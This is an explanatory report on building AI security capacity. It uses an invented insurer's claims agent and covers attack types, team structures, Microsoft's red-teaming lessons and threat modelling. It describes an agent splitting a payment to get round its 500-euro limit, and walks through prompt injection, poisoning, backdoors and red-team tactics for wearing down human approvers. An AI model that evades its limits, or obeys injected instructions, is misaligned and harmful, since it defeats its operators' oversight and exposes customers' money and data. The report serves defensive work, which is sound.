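# Building AI security capacity inside an organisation

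## What are an organisation's AI assets, and how can they be attacked?

AI security is the branch of information security that protects AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and limits the harm they can do when something goes wrong inside them. It became a concern for ordinary companies in the 2020s, when they began to run large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply) on their own business data. It grew more urgent when they connected those models to tools such as a mailbox, a customer database or a payment system. A model connected in this way can take actions as well as answer questions, and is usually called an AI agent.

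An organisation's in-house AI security capacity consists of staff who understand its AI systems, regular analysis of what could go wrong, policies, training, an incident plan and a record of legal duties. Most sizeable organisations already have a security team, so it makes sense to start from what that team does today.

### What a security team already does

Security staff describe their job as protecting three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see the information can see it. Integrity means that nobody changes it without authority, and availability means that people can get it when they need it. A thief who copies a customer list breaches confidentiality, a fraudster who edits the account number on an invoice breaches integrity, and a gang that encrypts a hospital's records and demands a ransom breaches availability.

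In a large company, the chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for security. A security operations centre monitors logs and alerts and starts the response to attacks. Application security staff check the software that the company writes or buys for flaws. A governance and compliance group writes the policies, keeps the register of risks and deals with auditors and regulators. In smaller companies, one person may do several of these jobs, or an outside firm may monitor the logs and alerts.

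The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, sorts the work into six functions. They come from version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST (2024) published as voluntary guidance for organisations of any size, sector or country:

- Govern: set the strategy, policy and responsibilities for cybersecurity risk, and check on them.
- Identify: know the organisation's assets, its suppliers and its current risks.
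- Protect: put safeguards in place, such as access control, staff training and data security.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident, contain it and report it.
- Recover: restore the assets and operations that the incident affected.

NIST puts Govern at the centre because it shapes how an organisation carries out the other five functions, and advises working on all six at once. The framework describes the results to achieve but not how to achieve them. NIST states that it applies to AI systems, so in principle it covers everything about AI, but "know your assets" is little help to an analyst who doesn't know what a prompt is or why anyone would steal one.

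*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a companion document meant to supply that detail. It describes what AI changes for each of the framework's outcomes and is written for readers who already run a security programme. It is a preliminary draft from December 2025, and NIST (2025) planned a fuller public draft for 2026, so details may change. It also covers using AI for defence and countering attackers who use AI, which are different jobs from protecting the AI that an organisation itself runs.

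### Developers, deployers and a motor insurer

How much an organisation has to protect depends on its place in the AI supply chain. Developers, such as OpenAI, train or adapt models, while deployers, such as a hospital that buys a transcription tool, run models in their own business, often ones made by someone else. Megas and colleagues write for both groups.

A company can be both a developer and a deployer. A bank that takes a published model and trains it further on its own correspondence becomes the developer of the resulting model, and must protect both that model and its training data. A company that only deploys models has less to protect but also less control. If a model it bought has a flaw, it usually has to wait for the supplier to deal with it, and until then can only restrict what the model can access.

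The running example is an invented European motor insurer with 2,000 staff, 12 of whom work in security. Its claims assistant is an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up policy records and can approve payments of up to 500 euros. The agent is built on a bought-in model that someone else trained, so the insurer is a deployer. A junior clerk doing the same job would need the same mailbox and database, and a similar spending limit.

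### The assets

An AI asset is anything an AI system depends on that an attacker could steal, alter or misuse. Megas and colleagues name models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data, together with their supply chains and the other systems on which the AI relies. Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, advises organisations to start by cataloguing the identities that belong to software rather than people: service accounts (logins for programs), API keys (passwords that one program presents to another) and delegation tokens (passes that let a program act on someone else's behalf). They would then trace where data enters and leaves the system (Saul, 2026). Combining the two approaches gives a list like this one.

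| AI asset | What a thief could do with a copy | What an attacker could do by altering or misusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers learned in training | Run the model without the developer's permission or its safety limits | Plant a hidden behaviour that reaches everyone who uses the model |
| Prompts: the standing instructions an organisation gives the model | Study the rules and find the gaps, such as which claims pass without a photograph | Change the rules for every conversation at once |
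| Training data | Read the personal details or trade secrets in it | Teach the model something false |
| Reference data: documents and records the model looks up while it works | Read customers' policies | Make a sound model give wrong answers |
| Agent memory: notes an agent keeps from one task to the next | Learn about earlier customers and cases | Leave a false note that steers later tasks |
| Credentials: keys, accounts and tokens | Log in as the agent, read its mailbox and approve payments | Widen the agent's permissions |
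| Evaluation environments: closed systems in which staff test a model | Learn the tests and prepare a bad model to pass them | Pass an unsafe model as safe, or open a way from the test system to live ones |
| Logs | Read whole conversations with customers | Delete the traces of an attack |

The order of importance differs sharply between the two kinds of organisation. For a developer of advanced models, the weights rank near the top because the company can cancel a stolen password within minutes but cannot cancel a stolen copy of the weights. The insurer may never hold its model's weights. Its most dangerous asset is the assistant's login, which gives access to the mailbox, the policy records and the payment system all at once. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security vendor, similarly argues for monitoring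 identities and tokens because deployed agents act through them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this argument, but it holds for the insurer, since everything the assistant does beyond producing text goes through some account.

A list of AI assets goes out of date quickly. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents stressed the need for detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents, identities and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. These records will miss any AI tool that an employee signed up for without telling anyone.

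### Five ways to attack them

Researchers have named more attacks than a newcomer needs to know. NIST (2026) lists a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning among its publications. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, separates unintended failures, such as user error, from deliberate ones, such as data poisoning, model extraction and backdoors. Five attacks cover most of what an organisation needs to know when it is starting out. The examples are invented.

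An attacker may need only an email address to carry out a prompt injection. The attacker places text in material that the model will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the organisation. Suppose a customer emails the insurer about a scratched bumper. At the foot of the message, the customer has added white text on a white background, stating that a senior handler has already checked the claim and that the assistant should approve 490 euros. A human clerk would not see this text, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the message. A different line might ask for another customer's address in the reply, so the attack threatens confidentiality as well as money. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the fault in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* to developers who join their own instructions to untrusted content in a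 single prompt, then treat the model's response as though a firm boundary had kept the two apart.

In data poisoning, the attacker alters training or reference data so that the model later misbehaves. If the insurer decided to train its assistant further on past claims, a ring of dishonest garages could spend a year submitting small, plausible claims that all contained the same odd phrase. Staff would pay them, the claims would enter the training data as good ones, and the next version of the assistant might treat the phrase as a sign that a claim is honest. Poisoning reference data is quicker. For example, someone with access to the list of standard repair prices could double a few of them.

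In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's abilities by questioning it, without breaking in. For example, a start-up could open an account with a developer, send several hundred thousand questions and train a cheaper model on the answers. Each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary customer's question. The copy is approximate, but it may be good enough to sell.

Stealing a model's weights gives an attacker the original model. For example, an attacker might infect the laptop of an engineer at an AI developer, find that the engineer's account can read the stored weights, and copy the files over several nights. The attacker can then retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it on other machines, where the developer cannot see how people use it or switch it off.

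An organisation can also bring an attack in itself by downloading a tampered third-party model. An analyst at the insurer wants to sort photographs of damaged cars and downloads a free model from a public library. Its name is one letter away from that of a well-known model. Whoever uploaded it trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The model sorts photographs correctly until a certain sticker appears on the windscreen, and then it reports a total loss. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because nobody tests with the sticker. NIST runs repeated test rounds for tools that detect such backdoors, called the TrojAI challenge, and lists the challenge as part of its AI security work.

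Of the five, prompt injection deserves most of the insurer's attention. Weight theft and extraction hurt the company that made the model. The insurer can avoid much of the danger from tampered models by controlling what its staff download, but it can't avoid prompt injection by refusing to read its customers' emails.

### Where existing practice falls short

Much of ordinary security also applies to AI assets. A file of weights needs the same access limits as any valuable file, a stolen API key calls for the same response as a stolen password, and a downloaded model needs the same caution as other software from an unknown source. The new difficulties come from how the model behaves.

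Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack security teams already know. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a programmer pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. They receive the insurer's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text, and David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt.

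Developers train models to rank an organisation's instructions above text from strangers, and filters catch crude attempts. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out, and an attacker can easily keep trying. If one malicious email in a thousand succeeded, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent a thousand would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The insurer ought to notice a thousand similar emails from one sender, but would find them harder to spot if they came from a thousand addresses. David C concludes, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, that the weakness may never go away completely and that defenders should work on reducing its impact. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, he urges developers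 to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a helper that a stranger can trick into misusing its authority. On that view, the 500-euro limit protects the insurer better than any wording in the prompt, provided that the payment system enforces it and the assistant cannot change it.

Faults in a model are also harder to fix than bugs in conventional software, where an engineer can normally change a faulty line, test the change and send out a patch. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and the same email may lead it to refuse a payment one day and make it the next. Megas and colleagues describe AI vulnerabilities as harder to predict, verify, diagnose and document than those of other computer systems, and say some are inherent in the model or its training data. Retraining the model, rewording its instructions or adding a filter changes how often the fault appears,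 and can disrupt behaviour that was fine before.

This affects testing and investigation as well as repair. If a hundred test emails produce no bad payments, the true failure rate on emails of that kind could still be as high as about three in a hundred, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that varying outputs make an incident hard to reproduce, and that the usual monitoring of networks, machines and logins may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Saul recommends writing down in advance how each system degrades and where a compromise could pass for normal behaviour. That is sensible, but it is a lot of work for a team of twelve.

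The remaining gap is that security practice developed around intruders attacking systems, whereas an AI agent can be the target of an attack but can also cause an incident by itself. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies named the second case a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that break its limits although neither its operator nor an attacker told it to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies distinguish this from a cybersecurity incident, where the system or its information is the target, because the AI is the source. US agency documents from late 2026 say "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of AI, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to change the term while keeping its legal scope, as described in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.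 A control incident can also harm outsiders, as it did Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and one of the victims that TechRadar lists.

Existing routines fit such an event badly. Responders usually disconnect an intruder's machine first, but an agent may have access to several services at once, and cutting off one machine can leave the other services open. Workshop participants also worried that agents may do damage faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The same article quotes NIST's report on the workshop, which warns that response procedures made for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

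The problem could arise at the insurer without an attacker. Its managers tell the assistant to clear a backlog of claims before the end of the month. A repair bill for 1,800 euros is over the assistant's limit, so it approves four payments of 450 euros. The security operations centre sees an authorised account making four permitted payments, and no alert goes off.

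## Who should do the work: AI specialists or the existing security team?

The insurer could catch the split repair bill with a rule that adds up all the payments on one claim. Any analyst in its security team could write that rule without knowing much about machine learning, but someone first has to realise that an agent might split a bill to stay under its limit. Organisations mainly get that kind of knowledge by setting up a separate AI security team, putting specialists inside the existing security team, training "champions" in product teams, or hiring outside contractors. Many combine several of these.

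### Four arrangements and their costs

Specialists in a separate team can spend weeks on one system and learn from each other. But they don't watch the logs or manage the logins, so they depend on other teams to notice attacks and fix faults. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, advises against a standalone team for the AI that a business uses, because it expects such a team to become another silo. Its *Designing the AI-First Security Organization*, which draws on discussions among security chiefs at a series of summits, recommends spreading the work across existing security functions and having a small group coordinate it. A separate team makes most sense for a company with many AI products to test, such as a large developer.

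A specialist inside the existing team sits next to the people who handle alerts and can teach them. But there are usually only one or two such specialists. Everyday work can take up their time, and if one resigns, the company loses much of its AI security knowledge. This arrangement suits deployers whose agents handle customers' data or money. Woods, in *AI security vs AI governance*, recommends extending existing teams and hiring only for expertise that staff cannot reasonably learn on the job. Woods writes for a recruitment firm, which makes the advice to hire sparingly a little more convincing.

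A champion is a developer or data scientist who spends part of the week on security. Evolve Security's *AI AppSec Champions* recommends starting with two or three volunteers in each major product team. Before anyone writes a new feature, the champion asks what outside content the model will read, what it can do as a result, and what would happen if that content contained hostile instructions. Champions pass difficult cases to experts. Evolve Security estimates that a first programme takes 8 to 12 weeks to set up, but it sells these programmes. It also gives no source for its claim that companies have 20 to 50 AI-capable developers for every security engineer who understands AI. Champions tend to miss attacks that pass through several systems, because each sees only one team's part. They suit companies where many teams add AI features faster than a central group can review them.

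Contractors bring experience of other clients' systems and have no stake in the launch date. However, much of their knowledge leaves with them, and a test in March does not cover a tool the company connects in April. Small organisations may have little choice but to use contractors. For a security team of one to five people, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests outsourcing monitoring and the search for vulnerabilities, and naming an employee to check the results.

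The table applies each arrangement to the insurer. The costs are invented round figures: 140,000 euros a year for an experienced AI security specialist, 110,000 for a security engineer, 90,000 for a developer, 1,600 a day for an outside tester and 2,000 for a training course. The salaries include taxes and overheads.

| Arrangement | What the insurer would pay for | Cost a year | What it would still miss |
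|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team | Three specialists, about the fewest who can cover holidays and check each other's work | 420,000 euros | Signs of an attack in everyday alerts, which untrained analysts would still handle |
| Specialist inside the team | One specialist, and a course for each of the 12 existing staff | 164,000 euros | Whatever comes up while the specialist is away |
| Champions | Half a day a week from eight developers in four teams, and a course for each | 88,000 euros, mostly in staff time | Attacks that cross several systems |
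| Contractors | Two tests of 15 days each | 48,000 euros | Anything that changes between tests |

### Microsoft's AI red team

The best-documented example of a separate team is Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded it in 2018, says in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that it includes experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology as well as security engineers. Members are fluent in 17 languages between them, and some never finished college. He also mentions military veterans and people who have been in prison, but doesn't say how many people are on the team.

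*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Apps and features made up 45 per cent of the products, models 24 per cent, plugins 16 per cent and Microsoft's "copilot" assistants 15 per cent, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The pace rose sharply in 2024, when the team carried out 67 operations, more than one a week, according to a Microsoft report cited by the technology news site DIGIT. The paper has 26 authors, but this is only a loose hint at the team's size, since some of them may work elsewhere in the company.

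Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from this work, and several are relevant to hiring. They advise testers to start with the harm a system could do and work backwards to the attack. The same model is much more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction, so a tester has to understand the business as well as the model.

Microsoft's testers found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematical ones. Academic researchers often calculate a hostile input from the model's internal numbers, which takes a lot of computing and access that most commercial systems don't give. In one operation, Microsoft's testers instead wrote prompts by hand in a language that is rare in training data, and got a system to reveal its internal functions. A prompt injection then made the system write a script calling those functions, and the testers ran the script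 to extract private user data. In another operation, they found a flaw that had little to do with AI and that an application security engineer would recognise straight away. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a specially made video file could make the server send requests to internal systems.

Other lessons suggest that the work also needs people from outside security. The team uses models to judge simple questions about other models' output, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. Models are less reliable judges in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team brings in experts for those subjects. It also works with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to learn how chatbots respond to people in distress. Harms of this kind are also hard to measure. To check an image generator for gender bias, testers sent each prompt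 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks, varies them and scores the results, because manual testing could no longer keep up. PyRIT also runs an attack many times to estimate how often it succeeds. Other Microsoft teams run the standard safety benchmarks for known harms, so the red team can look for harms that no benchmark covers yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the work to end, and they recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than it earns.

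These are Microsoft's accounts of its own team. The paper does not give the number of faults testers found or the share product teams fixed, so readers cannot calculate the team's value from it. Siva Kumar acknowledges that expertise can go out of date quickly. When the team first got access to GPT-4 in 2022, its existing tools, processes and list of known failures stopped working, and it had to start almost from scratch.

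Agents have since changed the work again. In April 2025 the team published a list of ways agents fail. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises that list after a year of tests on deployed agents, adding seven failure types. In one, a tampered plugin carries hostile instructions in plain language, so there is no malicious code for a scanner to find. In another, a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it doesn't have, and the agent assigning the tasks accepts the claim without checking.

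The testers succeeded most consistently at getting round the human who is supposed to approve an agent's actions. They wore approvers down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless, much as the insurer's assistant split the repair bill without any attacker's help. In several operations, an outside input led to a serious result, such as data theft, with no human action after the agent was started. Microsoft warns that tests of the model alone will not reveal these chains of events. Someone has to test the whole system, which takes conventional security skills as well as skill with prompts.

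Microsoft has the best-known separate team, but it now also depends on outside help and trained engineers. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published in July 2026, announced gifts to 18 university laboratories and a network of outside specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack. It described external expertise as "no longer supplemental". SecurityBrief reports that Microsoft also gave responsible AI training to nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers in a year, and built a tool called RAMPART that turns the red team's findings into repeatable tests.

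### Five specialised jobs

Job titles vary between companies, but five kinds of work come up repeatedly.

**An AI red teamer** tests AI systems by writing hostile prompts, tracing what a model can reach and breaking into the systems around it. Woods notes that people often come to AI security from adversarial testing or application security. Microsoft's experience supports this, since many of its attacks used conventional flaws. A security tester has to get used to a target that gives different answers to the same input, and has to repeat an attack many times before calling a system safe. A machine-learning engineer already knows this but would have to learn how intruders move between systems, which probably takes longer.

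**A machine-learning security engineer** protects models and the process that produces them. The Cloud Security Alliance lists the main tasks as verifying where a model came from, checking training data for tampering, keeping a record of every component, and requiring file formats that cannot run hidden code when loaded. A machine-learning engineer can move into this job more easily than a security engineer, because it requires knowing how training works and what a damaged dataset looks like. Most data problems are accidental, so the machine-learning engineer still has to learn to expect sabotage. Organisations that develop models need this role far more than those that only deploy them.

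**An agent identity and access engineer** gives each agent its own account, a named owner and a narrow set of permissions, and closes the account when the agent retires. The Cloud Security Alliance cites published estimates of 45 to more than 100 non-human identities per employee, though the estimates count different things. At the low end, the insurer would have 90,000, nearly all belonging to ordinary software. An identity engineer can learn most of the job without studying machine learning. The new part is that agents hand tasks to one another. Microsoft advises making each agent prove its identity cryptographically, because an attacker can trick an agent into giving a false one.

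**An AI incident responder** works out what an agent read, what it did and whether someone manipulated it. An experienced responder knows how to preserve evidence and build a timeline, but needs logs that connect each prompt to the actions that followed. The responder will sometimes also need an on-call machine-learning engineer, for instance to judge whether reverting to an earlier version of a model would remove the fault.

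**An AI governance lead** keeps track of which AI systems the organisation runs, who approved them and which laws apply. Woods says the job requires legal knowledge and enough technical understanding to judge how a system behaves. Neither kind of engineer is the obvious candidate, but data protection officers already assess the privacy risks of new systems, and much of that work carries over.

### Should AI security be its own discipline?

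The Cloud Security Alliance's main advice is that a company should first move existing staff into the new work, then use the results to decide whether it needs more people. The Alliance divides security into eleven functions and expects each to change in its own way. For example, it wants identity management to split into one group for people and one for machines, and it considers the machine group more urgent. ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, took a similar approach in April 2026. According to Woods, it published guidance that builds AI security into its existing certifications, including the CISSP, a widely held general qualification.

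The practical argument for this approach is that an attack on an AI system involves more than one team. OffSec's *Who Secures AI When It Touches Every Security Team?* (2026) describes one team testing a system, another monitoring it and a third investigating when something goes wrong. A few specialists cannot make every design decision or look into every alert. OffSec sells training, so it gains if companies agree, but the point about capacity is hard to dispute.

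People who see AI security as a distinct discipline point out that engineers cannot patch a prompt injection as they would an ordinary bug. Siva Kumar argues that protecting generative AI takes more than cybersecurity, because some of the worst outcomes are psychological or medical. Woods also accepts that some risks require specialists, and warns that companies that rely entirely on existing staff will miss dangers those staff have never faced.

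The two camps agree on more than it seems. The Cloud Security Alliance itself calls for a new group to build and run shared AI tools, and wants at least one leader with the authority to settle disputes. The camps disagree mainly over how much a good security engineer can learn in a few months on the job. Microsoft's results suggest an engineer can learn quite a lot about attacks on deployed agents in that time, since simple techniques and conventional flaws were often enough for an attack to succeed. Finding poisoned training data and backdoors is different because it requires understanding how a model learns from its training data.

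Workforce surveys are of limited help in choosing between AI specialists and the existing security team. In ISC2's 2025 study, which OffSec cites, 95 per cent of security professionals reported at least one skills gap in their team and 41 per cent named AI as the most pressing. The respondents were judging their own teams, and ISC2 sells certifications meant to close such gaps. A shortage of AI skills is also to be expected whichever group should do the work.

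Woods cites a report by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, and the accounting firm EY, which found that 57 per cent of privacy functions had taken on AI governance. This suggests that companies are extending existing teams, though not necessarily that they should. Woods also cites a 2025 IAPP report in which 77 per cent of organisations were building AI governance programmes and a third named a lack of qualified people as an obstacle. Deloitte, which sells consulting, found in 2026 that only one company in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. OffSec and Woods give no sample sizes for the percentages they quote, so small differences between the figures mean little.

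Both sides can cite a 2026 workforce report from the SANS Institute, a security training company. The Cloud Security Alliance cites it as evidence that teams are reorganising around skills rather than headcount, and that demand for new specialist roles roughly doubled in a year. Neither finding shows whether companies with specialists have fewer or smaller incidents, which a CISO choosing between the two approaches would want to know. The surveys do indicate that specialists are scarce, so a company that postpones the work until it can recruit a team of them may wait a long time.

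### Reporting lines and the power to stop a launch

An AI security lead who reports to the head of the product under review will find it hard to delay that product. Reporting to the CISO removes the most obvious conflict, provided the CISO can say no. BCG, a consultancy that compared several leading companies, recommends that the CISO set the rules and specify when security can step in, while technology and product teams carry out most of them. It also advises companies to define who can approve and release a new service. BCG does not name the companies it studied, so this is informed advice more than evidence.

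Microsoft separates the jobs further. Its red team only finds risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process that verifies, before release, that teams have dealt with the risks. A security team of twelve cannot copy this, but it can have different people set and approve an agent's permissions, as the Cloud Security Alliance also recommends. Governance leads often sit in the legal or privacy department rather than the security team. In mid-sized companies, a committee may share the governance job, according to Woods. A committee that meets monthly would struggle to stop a launch at short notice.

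The power to stop a launch also depends on quick reviews. According to Evolve Security, when a central team falls behind, product teams file a request for review and release the feature anyway, or tired reviewers approve systems they haven't properly examined. If the insurer gives its CISO a veto, it should also promise a decision within, say, five working days. The head of claims could appeal to the chief executive, who would sign any decision to overrule the CISO so that there is a record of who accepted the risk.

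### How far can AI tools replace security staff?

The Cloud Security Alliance judges that the most advanced AI models can already handle a meaningful share of security work, especially well-defined tasks such as reviewing code and finding vulnerabilities. It cites Mozilla, which used AI to help find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. People still had to confirm each one and decide which to fix first.

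Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering evidence before making a judgement, and that an agent can do much of the gathering. If the insurer investigates 20 alerts a day and gathering evidence for each takes 50 minutes, that is nearly 17 hours of work. If an agent did it and an analyst spent 15 minutes checking each result, analysts would spend 5 hours instead, which frees about one and a half people. Slankamenac doesn't expect smaller teams, because experienced staff must still decide what the agent may do, check its work and take over the hard cases. This is one practitioner's opinion, but the reasoning is sound.

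Reviewers can miss an agent's mistakes. Wrong answers are often well written and plausible, and a reviewer with a long queue may accept them. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests watching for signs of this, such as reviewers who almost never overrule the agent, or review times that shrink as the queue grows. It also worries about where future reviewers will come from, because junior analysts learn the job by sorting alerts, which is the work agents take over first. The Alliance therefore argues against cutting staff during the change, and suggests that juniors check agents' work under senior supervision.

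Testing is heading the same way. In November 2026 Microsoft wrote that agents are expanding what security teams can automate, including penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it). It said such an agent must find real weaknesses without going beyond what the test allows. Microsoft was promoting its own product, but the warning applies to any such agent. Every security agent is also another AI asset to protect, because it reads emails and logs that attackers can write and often holds more powerful credentials than the insurer's claims assistant.

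### What the insurer might choose

The insurer falls between the small and large organisations that the Cloud Security Alliance describes. For a mid-sized company, the Alliance suggests one named owner for the security of the company's AI, with existing teams doing most of the work. The insurer could move one of its application security engineers into that role and hire an ordinary security engineer as a replacement, which avoids competing for a scarce specialist.

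An identity engineer would spend half the week on AI agents' accounts. The data protection officer would spend one day a week on governance. Four developers in the two teams that maintain the claims software would act as security champions for half a day a week. Contractors would do the red teaming twice a year. The insurer would have no machine-learning security engineer because it doesn't train models.

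| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Replacement security engineer | 110,000 euros |
| Two outside tests | 48,000 euros |
| Courses for seven people | 14,000 euros |
| **New spending** | **172,000 euros** |
| Half the identity engineer's time | 55,000 euros |
| Time of four champions | 36,000 euros |
| One day a week of the data protection officer | 22,000 euros |
| **Existing staff time** | **113,000 euros** |

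This option costs 285,000 euros in total, well below the 420,000 for a separate team, and leaves the insurer less exposed if one person resigns. It is still a lot to spend on one claims assistant. The new spending alone equals 344 fraudulent payments at the 500-euro limit, or nearly one every day of the year, so preventing fraud on small claims probably doesn't justify it. The better reasons for the spending are the customer records the assistant can read and the other agents the insurer is likely to add.

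Before moving anyone, the insurer could also pay 24,000 euros for a single outside test. If the testers mostly find excessive permissions and missing payment checks, the existing team can fix them. If they find faults that nobody at the insurer can explain, or if the insurer decides to train a model on its own claims, the case for hiring a specialist is much stronger.

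## How is a threat-modelling exercise run on an AI system, and when is it repeated?

Whoever does the work at the insurer first needs to know what could go wrong with the claims assistant. Security staff call this step threat modelling. It produces a threat model, a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and what the organisation will do about it. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure as four questions from Adam Shostack, who used to run threat modelling at Microsoft: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job?

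The same four questions work for a payroll program and an AI agent. But an agent is harder to diagram, and a group that has only modelled payroll programs will overlook much of what can go wrong with an agent.

### Who attends, and what they draw

The insurer needs about six people for an afternoon. The engineer who owns AI security leads the session. A developer from the claims software team draws the system, because developers know its actual connections, which may differ from those in the official documents. The identity engineer knows what the assistant's login can access, and an analyst from the security operations centre knows which events are logged. An experienced claims handler knows how dishonest customers behave, and the data protection officer can estimate the damage from a leak of customer records.

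People without technical jobs are worth including in the exercise because they notice different things. *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes teaching threat modelling in 2017 to 25 staff of New York City Cyber Command, the agency that defends the city's computer systems. Each participant had to name the asset that everything else in their work depended on. Sixteen of the 18 technicians named a tool such as a firewall or a server, while four of the six support staff named relationships, funding or policies. One administrator used the exercise to work out the danger of wide-open permissions on a wiki and a shared drive.

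The group then draws a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties, programs, data stores and the flows between them. The insurer's diagram has two outside parties (customers and claims handlers) and three programs (the assistant's software, the supplier's model and the payment system). The five stores are the mailbox, the policy records, the standing instructions, the assistant's saved notes and the logs. Twelve flows connect them, from the customer's incoming email to the outgoing payment order.

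The team then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from something the insurer doesn't control to something it relies on. The most important ones lie between the assistant and the payment system, and between the assistant and the policy records, because once the model has read a customer's email, the customer could have determined anything it produces. Most people would draw a boundary around the insurer's network, with the assistant inside, but that is a mistake here because it treats the assistant's output as trusted.

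*Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, explains why agents fit badly into threat-modelling diagrams. An agent is a program, but it can also be a data store, a data flow and a person-like actor, and one part of the business may trust it while another should treat it as an outsider. Bishop Fox recommends treating agents as potential insider threats, much like a clerk who could be bribed or fooled.

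Finally, the group writes down its assumptions. The insurer might assume that the payment system itself rejects anything over 500 euros, and that only two people can edit the standing instructions. Someone should check both within the week, because a false assumption may have led the group to dismiss a real threat.

### STRIDE, and what it misses

STRIDE is the best-known aid for the second question. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, and its name is made of the initials of six types of threat:

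- Spoofing: someone poses as another person or program. A thief logs in with the assistant's key.
- Tampering: someone alters data without permission, for example by doubling a few standard repair prices.
- Repudiation: someone can deny having done something. A handler blames the assistant for a payment, and the logs can't settle it.
- Information disclosure: someone sees what they shouldn't. The assistant puts one customer's address in a reply to another.
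- Denial of service: someone makes a system unusable. A flood of emails with huge attachments holds up honest claims.
- Elevation of privilege: someone gains powers that the system should refuse them. A customer, who may only submit claims, gets one approved by hiding an instruction in an email.

The analyst goes through the diagram one element at a time. In the method Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, outside parties are open to spoofing and repudiation, programs to all six threat types, and stores and flows to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. For the insurer this gives 4 + 18 + 15 + 36 = 73 combinations of element and threat type, each with its own checklist of concrete threats. At three minutes a combination, the group would need more than three and a half hours, so analysts usually treat similar elements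 as one. For example, the assistant's lookups of records, instructions and notes can share one discussion.

Most attacks on AI fit one of STRIDE's six types. Data poisoning is a form of tampering, for example, and model extraction is a form of information disclosure. But an analyst who has never heard of data poisoning won't see that someone could use an archive of old claims to corrupt next year's model. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls STRIDE a good starting point that needs considerable additions for agents, because it has no categories for attacks on machine learning, unpredictable behaviour or agents that affect one another. STRIDE also assumes there is a culprit, so it doesn't fit a case where the assistant splits a repair bill to get under its limit and nobody has spoofed or tampered with anything.

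### What the AI catalogues add

Several free catalogues fill some of these gaps. ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, covers attacks on AI systems and borrows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version held 15 tactics (an attacker's goals), 66 techniques (the methods for reaching them), 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. That version also introduced a rating of the evidence behind each technique, whose "feasible" grade covers methods that have worked only in research settings. The rating is helpful to a team of twelve, which can't prepare for every method that has worked in research.

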